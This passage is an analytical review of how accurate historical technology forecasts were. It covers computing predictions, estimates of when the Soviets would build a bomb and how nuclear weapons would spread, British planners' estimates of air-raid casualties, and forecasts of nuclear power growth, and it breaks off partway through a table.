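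Kay's observation also points to a flaw in the scoring. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 comes true if progress is at least as fast as the forecaster expected. Kahn and Wiener could therefore have scored well in computing while badly underestimating how fast it would progress. This flaw can't fully explain why computing forecasts did better, because they also did better under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, which penalises forecasts when events arrive too early.

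A rival explanation is that the computing forecasts were easier. Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled informed people in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so we don't know which of them seemed obvious at the time. Pervasive business use of computers may have seemed much more likely than months of human hibernation. If ordinary engineers would have been right about 80% of the computing items and 30% of the rest, Kahn and Wiener would have done no better than the engineers in computing, where their score was highest. If they also got 40% of the rest right, they would have shown skill only in the fields where they seemed to do badly. Kott and Perconti likewise suspect that the gap they found reflects differences in the nature and maturity of the technologies.

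The two explanations overlap, since a steady trend is one thing that makes a forecast easy. But others can copy the method only if the computing forecasts were easy because of a trend, rather than because of loose wording. One of the four best-rated forecasts, "multiple applications for lasers and masers", listed uses from measuring and welding to illumination and weapons, so almost any progress with lasers would have fulfilled it. The published scores don't show how much of the gap comes from forecasts like this.

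Luu's criticism of Kurzweil shows that a forecaster can believe in trends and still extrapolate badly. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that it was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that growth had been roughly linear or slowing since 1950.

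The high accuracy rate for computing forecasts also excludes whatever forecasters failed to predict. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) examined 40 "breakthrough" technologies that the editors of MIT's *Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too broad to assess. Of the other 33, only four had sales above $10 billion by about 2015, and 14 had sales below $100 million. Funk also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the editors had missed, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. All eight depended on computing, the field where forecasts are thought to be most reliable.

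Funk found the missed technologies by searching the business press for successes, so his count shows that the editors missed large markets but not how their record compares with anyone else's. His results also depend on the year of scoring. Natural language processing, which the editors picked in 2001, had sales of only $1–5 billion in his data but would look far better now that chatbots are in wide use. Counts of missed technologies are rare, but *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) includes another. Clinicians judged predictions that experts made in 2001 about Alzheimer's and heart disease. They rated 15 of the 17 predictions as close to correct or at least in the right direction, but three breakthroughs had occurred that none of the experts predicted.

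### Muehlhauser's objections and what survives them

Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy gives several reasons for doubting that anyone can learn much from these records. Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they would have to be. The RAND report predicted that soldiers would carry a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942, so Mullins's researchers wondered whether they had misunderstood the prediction. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check, because governments stop collecting the relevant figures or sources disagree. Mullins could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts that she considered clear enough to assess, and the rest may have had a different success rate.

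Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Kahn and Wiener came unusually close to giving them. They listed 100 innovations as very likely and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of those judgments. They described a separate list of 25 less likely innovations as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser calculates that this means probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have given each innovation on the main list more than an 83% chance. About 45% of the main list came true. The odds they gave make it hard to accept their statement that the book was not an attempt to predict the future.

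None of the headline percentages has a baseline, so a high score may only reflect easy predictions. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody who produced or funded the most prominent forecasting exercises ever went back to check them. Forecasters who expect no one to check their predictions have less reason to be careful, so these records may understate what careful forecasters could achieve. Because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, a difference in accuracy between methods may come from the people or subjects involved.

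Given these objections, no overall accuracy rate is reliable enough to apply to a new technology. It is still unclear whether experts are better at predicting if an event will happen at all, and how accuracy changes for forecasts more than ten years ahead. The finding that quantitative trends predict timing better is more believable because the Fye and Mullins studies both reported it, but computer models did about as well in Mullins's sample, and neither study controlled for the subject of the forecasts.

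Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than forecasts in other fields, across studies with different judges and scoring rules. Vague wording alone could explain this gap only if it had favoured computing in every study. The cause of the gap is still unsettled. The evidence that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident also holds up, because a few disputed gradings could not close the gap between their expected success rate of more than 83% and the actual rate of about 45%, but it concerns only one pair of forecasters.

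In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions made by Americans in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and technical expertise made little difference to accuracy. Predictions about the effects of new technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. Effects are harder to define and grade, so some of the gap may come from how the predictions were scored.

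## How well did forecasters predict the atomic bomb and its spread?

Forecasters tried to predict whether an atomic bomb was possible, when the Soviet Union would have one, and how many other countries would follow. They had no earlier cases for the first question, two for the second, and a short but growing list for the third. For years that list did not help much, because most forecasters looked at what countries could build and paid too little attention to what they wanted.

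### Was a bomb possible?

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good data from his own laboratory, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei the year before by firing protons at them. Each split released much more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed. In a roughly typical early experiment, one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, each proton carried 0.5 million electronvolts, and each split released 17 million. The experimenter therefore put in about three million times as much energy as came out.

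Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and looked for a way around the problem. Nuclei repel protons because both have a positive charge, but they do not repel neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could keep doubling. After 80 doublings, this chain reaction would have involved about as many nuclei as half a kilogram of uranium contains, and nobody would have to supply the energy for each split. He applied for a patent in 1934.

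Rutherford was right about the one method whose yield he extrapolated, but he wrongly treated its limits as limits on every way of releasing nuclear energy. Szilard reasoned from a mechanism, but he had no measurement showing that a suitable element existed, and one of his early candidates, beryllium, does not work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann supplied the missing evidence in December 1938, when they discovered that neutrons could split uranium. Experiments in early 1939 showed that the splitting released more neutrons.

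In 1933, Szilard argued that a chain reaction was possible if such an element existed, but the evidence of the time could not show how likely that was. He could use the argument to decide which experiments to do, which was more useful than a confident forecast either way. People remember Szilard because the element turned out to exist, so this pair does not show that physical reasoning beats extrapolation in general.

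### When would the Soviet Union have one?

After August 1945 forecasters had an easier problem, with one known technology and one likely rival, the Soviet Union. Historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their estimates of when the Soviets would build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three different ranges in three months. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

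| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Estimate | Implied date | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 7–10 years with normal peacetime effort | 1952–55 | 3–6 |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5–20 years, depending on effort and secrecy | 1950–65 | 1–16 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15–20 years in complete secrecy | 1960–65 | 11–16 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 | 2 |
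| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | March 1946 | About 5 years | 1951 | 1½ |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | 1953 | 4 |

Every estimate in the table predicted a later date than the actual one. Under the 30% rule that Fye and Mullins used, Bethe and Seitz's estimate is borderline, and Szilard's and the CIA's fail.

Some forecasters not in the table were much further off, and at least one was wrong in the other direction. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that Russia might need only two years, then raised his estimate to five within months. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not succeed "for a long time to come", which he later called "a bad guess". Because guesses ranged from two years to never, a single good estimate is weak evidence of skill.

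Gordin first explains that forecasters had little history to use. The Americans had built a bomb in about three and a half years, the Germans had failed, and forecasters had to place the Soviet Union somewhere between them. Their estimates depended on which part of the American work they thought had been hard. Groves, an engineer, thought it was the industrial plant, and he judged that the war-damaged Soviet economy could not do the job quickly under normal conditions. But Stalin put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population, took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe, and sent prospectors across Central Asia to look for uranium.

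Groves's October testimony looks more accurate if we read it as a conditional forecast. He said the time needed would depend on how "all-out" the effort was and how far the other country neglected security. The low end of his range implies October 1950, only about a year too late, so he may just have underestimated how hard Stalin would try. But that explanation is a little too generous, because Groves expected secrecy to slow the work greatly, and the Soviet project was both all-out and secret.

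Secrecy also helps explain why people with more classified information tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew that a trust under his control had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, which gave him a reason for pessimism about Soviet prospects that most outside commentators lacked. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, and prospectors later found that it was reasonably plentiful. The Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project were also secret, so the forecasters did not explicitly allow for their help. Groves knew more about the spying than the others did but seems to have ignored it.

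CIA analysts relied on the same belief about uranium. Their estimates of when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb became more precise but less accurate over time, as Steury (2005) shows in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 they gave a range of 1950 to 1953. On 24 August 1949 they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and the Soviet test came five days later.

The analysts had taken their figures for Soviet ore from prewar geological surveys. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for making uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts decided that known ore reserves could not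 support so large a programme, and they kept their estimate. The Soviets were already using deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

The analysts also based their timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had, at best, a small reactor like the one that first ran in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit". Steury concludes that American experience was not a valid guide, because the Soviets could draw on espionage, captured German scientists and published information, and already knew that a bomb would work.

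The dates suggest a narrower error. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, and the first Soviet test followed 32 months later, almost exactly the time the Americans took between the same two steps. The analysts had dated the start of this interval about five months too late, then added more than three years to their best estimate, mostly because they overestimated a uranium shortage. The match is only one case and may still be luck. The Soviets had to use ore that often contained only 1–2% uranium, which may have happened to offset what they gained from spies and from knowing that a bomb could be built.

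Many forecasters were also vague about what they were predicting. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to build one, running a reactor, testing a device or owning a stockpile that could reach American cities. Gordin points out that people could keep saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without noticing that they had moved the date. Even the two dates the CIA gave in 1948 fit the five-year figure. Mid-1950 was about five years after the first American explosions, and mid-1953 was about five years after the CIA made its estimate. So many people gave the same number that they seemed to agree, but their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted.

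The physicists came closest to predicting when the Soviet Union would test a bomb. Soon after President Truman announced the test, Time called some of the early guesses "remarkably accurate". Gordin thinks the physicists were close partly for the wrong reason. Many of them had met the leading Soviet physicists before the war and rightly expected them to solve the scientific problems. But the industrial difficulties that Groves had worried about took up most of the Soviet project's time, and the physicists' estimate was close because Stalin forced the industrial work along so fast.

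That seems a little unfair to Bethe and Seitz. They considered each country's incentives, technology and access to uranium as well as its scientists. The sentence that Time quoted was about what "determined" nations could do, and the Soviet Union under Stalin was determined. Their article also discussed France and China, which tested bombs in 1960 and 1964, and Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland, which never built one. Knowing how fast a determined country could build a bomb did not help anyone predict which countries would be determined to build one.

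### How many countries would follow?

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveys sixty years of forecasts by US intelligence agencies and independent experts. Every country that built the bomb had appeared beforehand on at least one list of suspects, but the lists were long. If every country that forecasters ever placed in the top tier had built the bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers when Yusuf wrote, instead of nine. Most of the countries on the lists never started a weapons programme.

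Forecasters listed too many countries mainly because they counted technical capability and neglected intent. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, scored countries on their technology and industry and found 12 that could make a few plutonium weapons within five years. Of these, France tested its first bomb that year, China in 1964 and India in 1974. The other nine, which included Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany, never tested one. The study may well have been right about what the 12 countries could do, but people mistook that for what they would do. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was able to. Two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, judged that Canada had been able to make them since 1957, yet it had not done so.

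Forecasters also got the timing wrong partly because they neglected countries' intent. In 1957 US analysts expected no Chinese test for more than a decade, but China tested a bomb seven years later. In 1963 they expected an Indian test in 1967 or 1968, but it came in 1974. The Soviet Union and China beat most forecasts because they were determined, despite being short of resources. India took longer than predicted because it had the means but had not decided whether to build a bomb. There were exceptions, such as a 1960 estimate that correctly placed the first Chinese test between 1962 and 1964.

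Forecasts that considered intent did better. In February 1963 the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, told President John F. Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Israel, West Germany, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan and South Africa. Only China and Israel had them ten years later. (Israel has never admitted it, but most analysts think it had weapons by the late 1960s.) But McNamara had also rated each country's motivation, and those two had the highest ratings of the eight. He rated China "high", Israel "moderate to high", West Germany "moderate", and the other five "low" or "unclear". With so few cases this could be chance, and he gave Egypt the same rating as Israel, though Egypt never built a bomb.

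Beaton and Maddox had done something similar in 1962. They estimated when each of ten countries could build a bomb and also described its attitude. They classed only China as set on going nuclear, and described India and Israel as keeping the option open. Of the ten, only those three ever built weapons. But Beaton gave up this caution after China's test, and in 1966 he wrote that eight more countries could go nuclear between 1975 and 1985, and that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Yusuf finds the same reaction in other forecasters, who became more pessimistic after China's test and again after India's. They seem to have given more weight to a single new case than to the many countries that were not building weapons.

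### Did the warnings prevent the outcome?

Kennedy made the best-known forecast of the bomb's spread at a press conference on 21 March 1963. He said he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and by 1975, 15 or 20". He also described a possible future in the 1970s "in which 15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". The actual number was five or six in 1970 and six or seven in 1975, depending on whether one counts Israel.

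Kennedy was speaking about negotiations for a nuclear test ban, and later writers often leave out his "unless". Yusuf, for example, says he predicted 15 to 25 new nuclear states, but Kennedy was giving a possible total, with a condition attached. A lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2020) defends him by arguing that he meant to warn people, not to predict. Governments agreed on a partial test ban later in 1963 and finished negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If alarm about the spread of nuclear weapons led to these agreements, and the agreements held countries back, the forecast was self-altering.

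This defence is sometimes right, but it can be used to excuse any warning that did not come true. In *The Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that experts misread the past. They borrowed the word "proliferation" from biology, where cells multiply by themselves, and came to think of the spread of nuclear weapons as something that happens unless somebody stops it. By the most pessimistic count that Pelopidas cites, 39 countries have at some point engaged in nuclear activities that might have led to a bomb. He counts 28 that gave up their nuclear ambitions and ten that succeeded. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, gives the more familiar view that the United States and other countries have been relatively successful at preventing the spread.

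Checking whether a forecast's deadline passed before any remedy could work can help to distinguish a forecast that prompted people to prevent what it predicted from one that was simply mistaken. In a televised debate in October 1960, Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. Only five had tested a bomb by then. The partial test ban was a year old and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not exist, so neither can explain much of the gap. However, "capacity" could mean only the ability to build a bomb, so this forecast again blurs the difference between being able to build one and having one.

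Another test is to look at what happened inside the countries on the list. If a government never wanted the bomb, or lost interest before anyone put pressure on it, the forecast was wrong about that country. Pelopidas gives the example of Egypt, which started a programme in the 1950s and dropped it around the start of the 1970s. By then Egypt had lost a war to Israel, the Israeli programme was better known, and Egypt had no clear promise of Soviet protection. The theory that one country's bomb pushes its neighbours into building their own predicts that Egypt would have continued. In 1975 the CIA also named South Korea and Taiwan among ten countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear explosives. American pressure halted weapons work in both during the 1970s, so prevention is a good explanation of why the forecast failed for these two.

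Researchers can also compare countries covered by a policy with countries that were not. Britain and France built bombs although the United States had promised to defend them, while South Africa and Libya gave up their programmes without any such promise. Security guarantees were therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary to prevent proliferation, though they may still have influenced West Germany and Japan.

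The best evidence would come from forecasters who predicted what would happen both with and without a policy. US analysts came close in 1960, when they wrote that European countries able to build the bomb would hold back as long as American guarantees stayed credible. The guarantees lasted and those countries did hold back, so that part of the forecast was correct, but what they would have done without credible guarantees remains untested.

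In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, the political scientist Paul Poast makes a related point about John Mearsheimer's prediction, after the Cold War, that Europe would return to large-scale war. Mearsheimer had assumed that NATO would dissolve, but it expanded instead. Poast says the forecast therefore seems to have been quite accurate. It would be safer to call it untested, since peace in a Europe with NATO is weak evidence about a Europe without it. Much of Kennedy's warning is also better described as untested.

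On this evidence, the forecasts were partly mistaken and partly helped prevent the spread they predicted. Alarming estimates influenced American policy, which stopped some weapons programmes. But many of the listed countries never had a programme, so American policy could only have mattered there by keeping demand for weapons low. Nobody can reliably measure how much of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome each explanation accounts for.

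### Forecasts over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of these problems, because the forecasters gave probabilities in advance and the researchers scored all of them. The study uses forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Each time, participants judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Twenty of the candidates were countries, and the other was any terrorist or similar group. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

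The samples were small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 13 specialized in nuclear weapons or their spread. Of the 34, 11 specialized in proliferation and nine in border disputes. Participants decided for themselves whether they met the researchers' description of a specialist, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could choose only multiples of 10%, so anyone who thought a risk was 2% had to round it to zero.

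The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. It also shows the scores for always answering zero and for always giving the period's true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear proliferation** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
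| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The specialists clearly beat both the generalists and the simple rules at forecasting nuclear proliferation 10 and 25 years ahead. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. The specialists did no better than the generalists at forecasting border changes, and both groups were only slightly better than the base rate at 25 years.

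*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measured how well the forecasters distinguished countries that went nuclear from those that did not. In randomly drawn pairs of 25-year forecasts, one for each kind of country, specialists gave the higher probability to the country that went nuclear 97% of the time, and generalists did so 89% of the time. For forecasts about borders, the 25-year figure was about 75%.

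The specialists also avoided the worst of the earlier alarmism. When they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. The few specialists in the 1988 group gave India an average chance of 75% of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years. Yusuf writes that virtually no one expected it to do so in 1998, so the date was more of a surprise than the declaration itself.

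These results rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and because the forecasters judged two of them in both years, the three countries account for five of the 42 outcomes. The researchers' significance tests compare 126 combinations of country and period, but forecasts for the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years overlap heavily, so the tests overstate the certainty of the specialists' advantage. The researchers say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a realistic chance of being right.

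They also consider how easily events could have gone another way. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance within 25 years, and it had not tested a weapon by 2022. If it had, the specialists' advantage would have grown slightly, but it would have shrunk if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed.

### Why proliferation was predictable

Slow change helps any forecaster, because the present situation usually lasts for years. Over 25 years, only 12% of the proliferation outcomes were changes, so always predicting no change would have been right 88% of the time. A weapons programme also takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, so observers can often detect it before it produces a weapon. But slowness can't be the whole explanation, because borders also changed slowly and border specialists had no advantage.

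The more important difference seems to be that specialists knew what causes a country to build the bomb. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions would give a forecaster most of what they need: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether its government thinks its survival is at stake, whether an alliance or treaty could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or economic help could persuade it to stop. One participant reasoned in much this way in 1997, writing that many countries could build a bomb but that powerful forces held most of them back. This forecaster picked out South Asia and North Korea as places where sanctions would be too weak, and predicted that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away from a bomb. North Korea first tested one nine years later.

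Borders change for much more varied reasons. A secession in Sudan and a war between Armenia and Azerbaijan have little in common, and someone who understands one may know nothing useful about the other. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, who commented on the study, calls the difference "causal regularity". He thinks specialists have an advantage when a process is regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone can see it.

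The generalists made a milder version of the mistake of the 1960s. Etel Solingen, another commentator, suggested that they expected countries with the technology and a dangerous neighbour to build the bomb. Their forecasts mostly fit this explanation. They gave higher probabilities than the specialists to countries such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia (14% against 6% for Saudi Arabia), but slightly lower ones to Germany and Iran. Poast adds that people without technical knowledge tend to underestimate how hard a nuclear weapon is to build.

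By 1988, after about forty years of cases, history was also a better guide to proliferation than it had been for McNamara or Healey in the early 1960s. Forecasters had seen Sweden, Japan and West Germany go decades without building the bomb, and could no longer believe that every capable country would build one.

The same participants had no such record when they forecast nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists got the better score. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years. If one had happened, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists.

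## Why did early experience mislead forecasts of bombing and nuclear power?

British air-raid planners between the wars badly overestimated deaths from bombing, and forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s badly overestimated the growth of nuclear power. Unlike forecasters of the first Soviet bomb, who had almost nothing to count, both groups had measurements of the technology they were forecasting. In 1937 British planners considered an attack that would kill 600,000 people in two months, but enemy action killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War. A leading forecast of the world's nuclear capacity in 2000 was ten times too high.

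### Fifty casualties per ton

*The Expected Attack*, a chapter in Titmuss's (1950) official history of Britain's wartime social services, traces the forecast of air-raid casualties to the First World War. Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and killed or injured 4,820 people, or 16 per ton. In London, the rate was 52 per ton in sixteen night raids and 121 in two day raids. In 1924 the Air Staff, the Royal Air Force's planners, thought it "fair to assume" 50 casualties per ton in densely populated areas, a third of them deaths.

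The planners then needed a figure for the weight of bombs an enemy would drop. The heaviest German raid of 1914–18 had dropped only three tons on London, so they estimated what a future enemy's aircraft could carry.

| Date of estimate | Assumed attack, tons a day | Casualties a day at 50 per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100, falling to 50 by the third day | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
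| 1934 | 150 at most | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644, with up to 3,500 on the first day | 32,200, with up to 175,000 on the first day |
| 1939 | 700 for the first fortnight | 35,000 |

For the 1937 figure, the Air Staff expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons a day. They assumed that a third would attack France, then subtracted more for bad weather, British defences and other losses. The casualty forecast was therefore a historical base rate multiplied by an inside-view estimate of German strength.

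In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated war planning, assumed a 60-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. Those totals correspond to 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days, or 36,000 tons, at 50 casualties per ton. The Ministry of Health used similar arithmetic to estimate that it needed between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. In April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms. According to Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, most senior civil officials no longer knew by 1937 where the figure of 50 had come from.

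### Where the error came from

The bombing of Britain in 1940 provides a rough test of the 1937 forecast. Two appendices to the official history, *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* and *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, show that Germany dropped about 34,900 tons that year, close to the 36,000 tons the forecast assumed. Britain suffered about 108,000 casualties, or 3 per ton, instead of the predicted 1.8 million.

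The Air Staff had meant their figure only for crowded cities. Titmuss, in *Arithmetic of Stress*, puts the rate for London and other large cities at 15 to 20 casualties per ton, so the figure was about three times too high even there. Most of the remaining gap probably arose because planners applied a big-city rate to every ton. In the London region, the rate fell from about 20 casualties per ton in the most crowded districts to 2.9 in the least crowded.

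The tonnage figures are uncertain because, until September 1941, officials based them mostly on estimates of how many German aircraft had flown. German claims of the tonnage dropped in seven heavy raids were 2.7 times as high as the official figures, and if those claims were right, each ton did even less harm.

The planners also expected a much higher rate of bombing than actually occurred. At 700 tons a day, London would have received 9,800 tons in a fortnight, but piloted German aircraft dropped about 9,300 tons on it in the whole war. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008), a post on a history blog, combines the most pessimistic official assumptions and arrives at a figure of more than two million people killed or seriously injured in two months. The actual number for the whole war was about 147,000.

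The casualties-per-ton multiplier was unreliable because the sample was tiny. It was based on 1,088 casualties from about 21 tons of bombs, and two of the sixteen night raids caused over 40% of them. One disaster at a printing works killed 38 people and injured 85. British anti-aircraft shells caused another 130 casualties, and a rush into a shelter caused 28.

A later official history gave the weight of bombs as 24.5 tons. Using that figure and leaving out the shells and the rush reduces the rate from 52 to 38 per ton. Leaving out the printing works as well reduces it to 33. A forecaster shouldn't discard disasters like the one at the printing works, because they are part of bombing, but a single building shouldn't change a national forecast this much.

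The day-raid rate was even less reliable. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015) reports that the raid of 13 June 1917 killed 162 people and injured 432, an eighth of all casualties in Britain during that war. The Air Staff's report gave the number of injured as 532.

Using London's casualty rate instead of the national one was defensible for London, since crowding increases casualties. The planners also used the lower night rate even though they expected mostly day raids, so they weren't simply choosing the worst figure.

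The Home Office's decision in 1938 to raise the multiplier to 72 casualties per ton is harder to defend. It relied on raids on Barcelona that March, in which 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. About six months later, the Home Office received figures for nearly all of the Spanish Civil War, during which 730 tons had fallen on the city and caused 17.2 casualties per ton. British cities later had almost the same rate. Titmuss found no clear evidence that all the officials who needed the lower figure ever saw it.

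Officials forecasting property damage also chose an extreme period. They used the figure of £35,000 of damage per ton of bombs from raids in the year to May 1918, rather than the £14,250 per ton for the whole of the First World War.

A fixed multiplier also didn't account for people moving away or protecting themselves. By the end of September 1939, 1.4 million people, 17% of the population, had left Greater London. The Ministry of Home Security estimated from a survey of South London that deaths and serious injuries from one common type of bomb would have halved if everyone with a shelter nearby had used it, instead of only about half.

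The government organised shelters and evacuation because it expected heavy casualties, so the forecast itself affected how many there were. But shelters can't explain most of the error, since six in ten people in central London were still sleeping in their own homes in November 1940.

The planners also made some forecasts that were too optimistic. Before the war they had studied damage to houses mainly as a question of compensation, and they underestimated how many people would need somewhere to live. On average, each ton of high explosive dropped on a built-up area made about 80 people temporarily homeless and 35 permanently homeless. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least temporarily, and the authorities were not ready for them.

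### The panic that did not come

Planners based their predictions of mass panic on even weaker evidence. In the winter of 1917–18, more than 100,000 Londoners sheltered in Underground stations night after night. After considering such reports, a government committee concluded in 1924 that the effect of future raids on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical damage. In 1934 Winston Churchill told Parliament that at least three or four million people would flee London. Eighteen mental health experts warned the Ministry of Health in 1938 that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

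Titmuss's *Argument of Strain* reports that hospitals and clinics saw fewer patients with neurotic illnesses during the raids of 1940–41. Suicides among women fell, and convictions for drunkenness had halved by 1942. In a study of over 28,000 psychiatric clinic cases from 1940–42, psychiatrists connected only about 3% with air raids. Fewer people left Greater London during the bombing than had left around the outbreak of war, before any bombs fell there.

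The psychiatrists had reasoned by analogy from soldiers in the First World War, and sometimes only from soldiers who had broken down. They thought civilians would cope worse because they had no training or military discipline. But soldiers, unlike most civilians, were separated from their families and couldn't leave. If those conditions helped cause the breakdowns, the analogy fails Hesse's test. Better evidence was available before the war, in May 1939, when a psychiatry professor from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the Spanish Civil War had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness.

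Later historians have questioned how well civilians coped. In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* (2004), Jones, Woolven and colleagues found little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but they left open whether doctors had treated some distress as stomach or heart trouble. Croft (2016) found that wartime doctors disagreed about how common neurosis was, and argues that official policy helped create the story that the war caused few psychological disorders. The forecast of mass panic was still wrong, but it is less certain that the bombing did little psychological harm.

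The raids also did not show how people would have behaved under the attack the planners expected. In *Public Panic and Morale*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues attribute civilians' resilience partly to the German bombers' inability to deliver a concentrated attack over a wide area.

### Nuclear power's vanishing gigawatts

Forecasters of nuclear power also began with a small sample. The US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) shows that the United States had 13 reactors at the end of 1965, with a total capacity of 0.8 gigawatts (GW), less than that of a single large modern reactor (about 1 GW). Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency, list successive forecasts of American capacity in 1980. The country had 51.8 GW that year.

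| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980, GW | Forecast divided by actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 150 | 2.9 |
| 1971 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 |

The earliest forecast was the closest, and for nine years the forecasts became less accurate as 1980 approached. There was still too little operating experience to justify the jump in the forecast from 95 to 145 GW between 1966 and 1967. A more likely reason is a boom in orders. Krymm and Charpentier, in *Nuclear Power Development* (1980), count 27 reactors ordered from 1953 to 1964, then 14 in 1965, 23 in 1966 and 33 in 1967. Utilities may later delay or cancel plants they have ordered.

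Forecasts for 2000 were much further off. According to the IAEA, the world had 351 GW at the end of that year.

| Forecast of world capacity in 2000 | GW | Forecast divided by actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | 2,450–3,950 | 7–11 |
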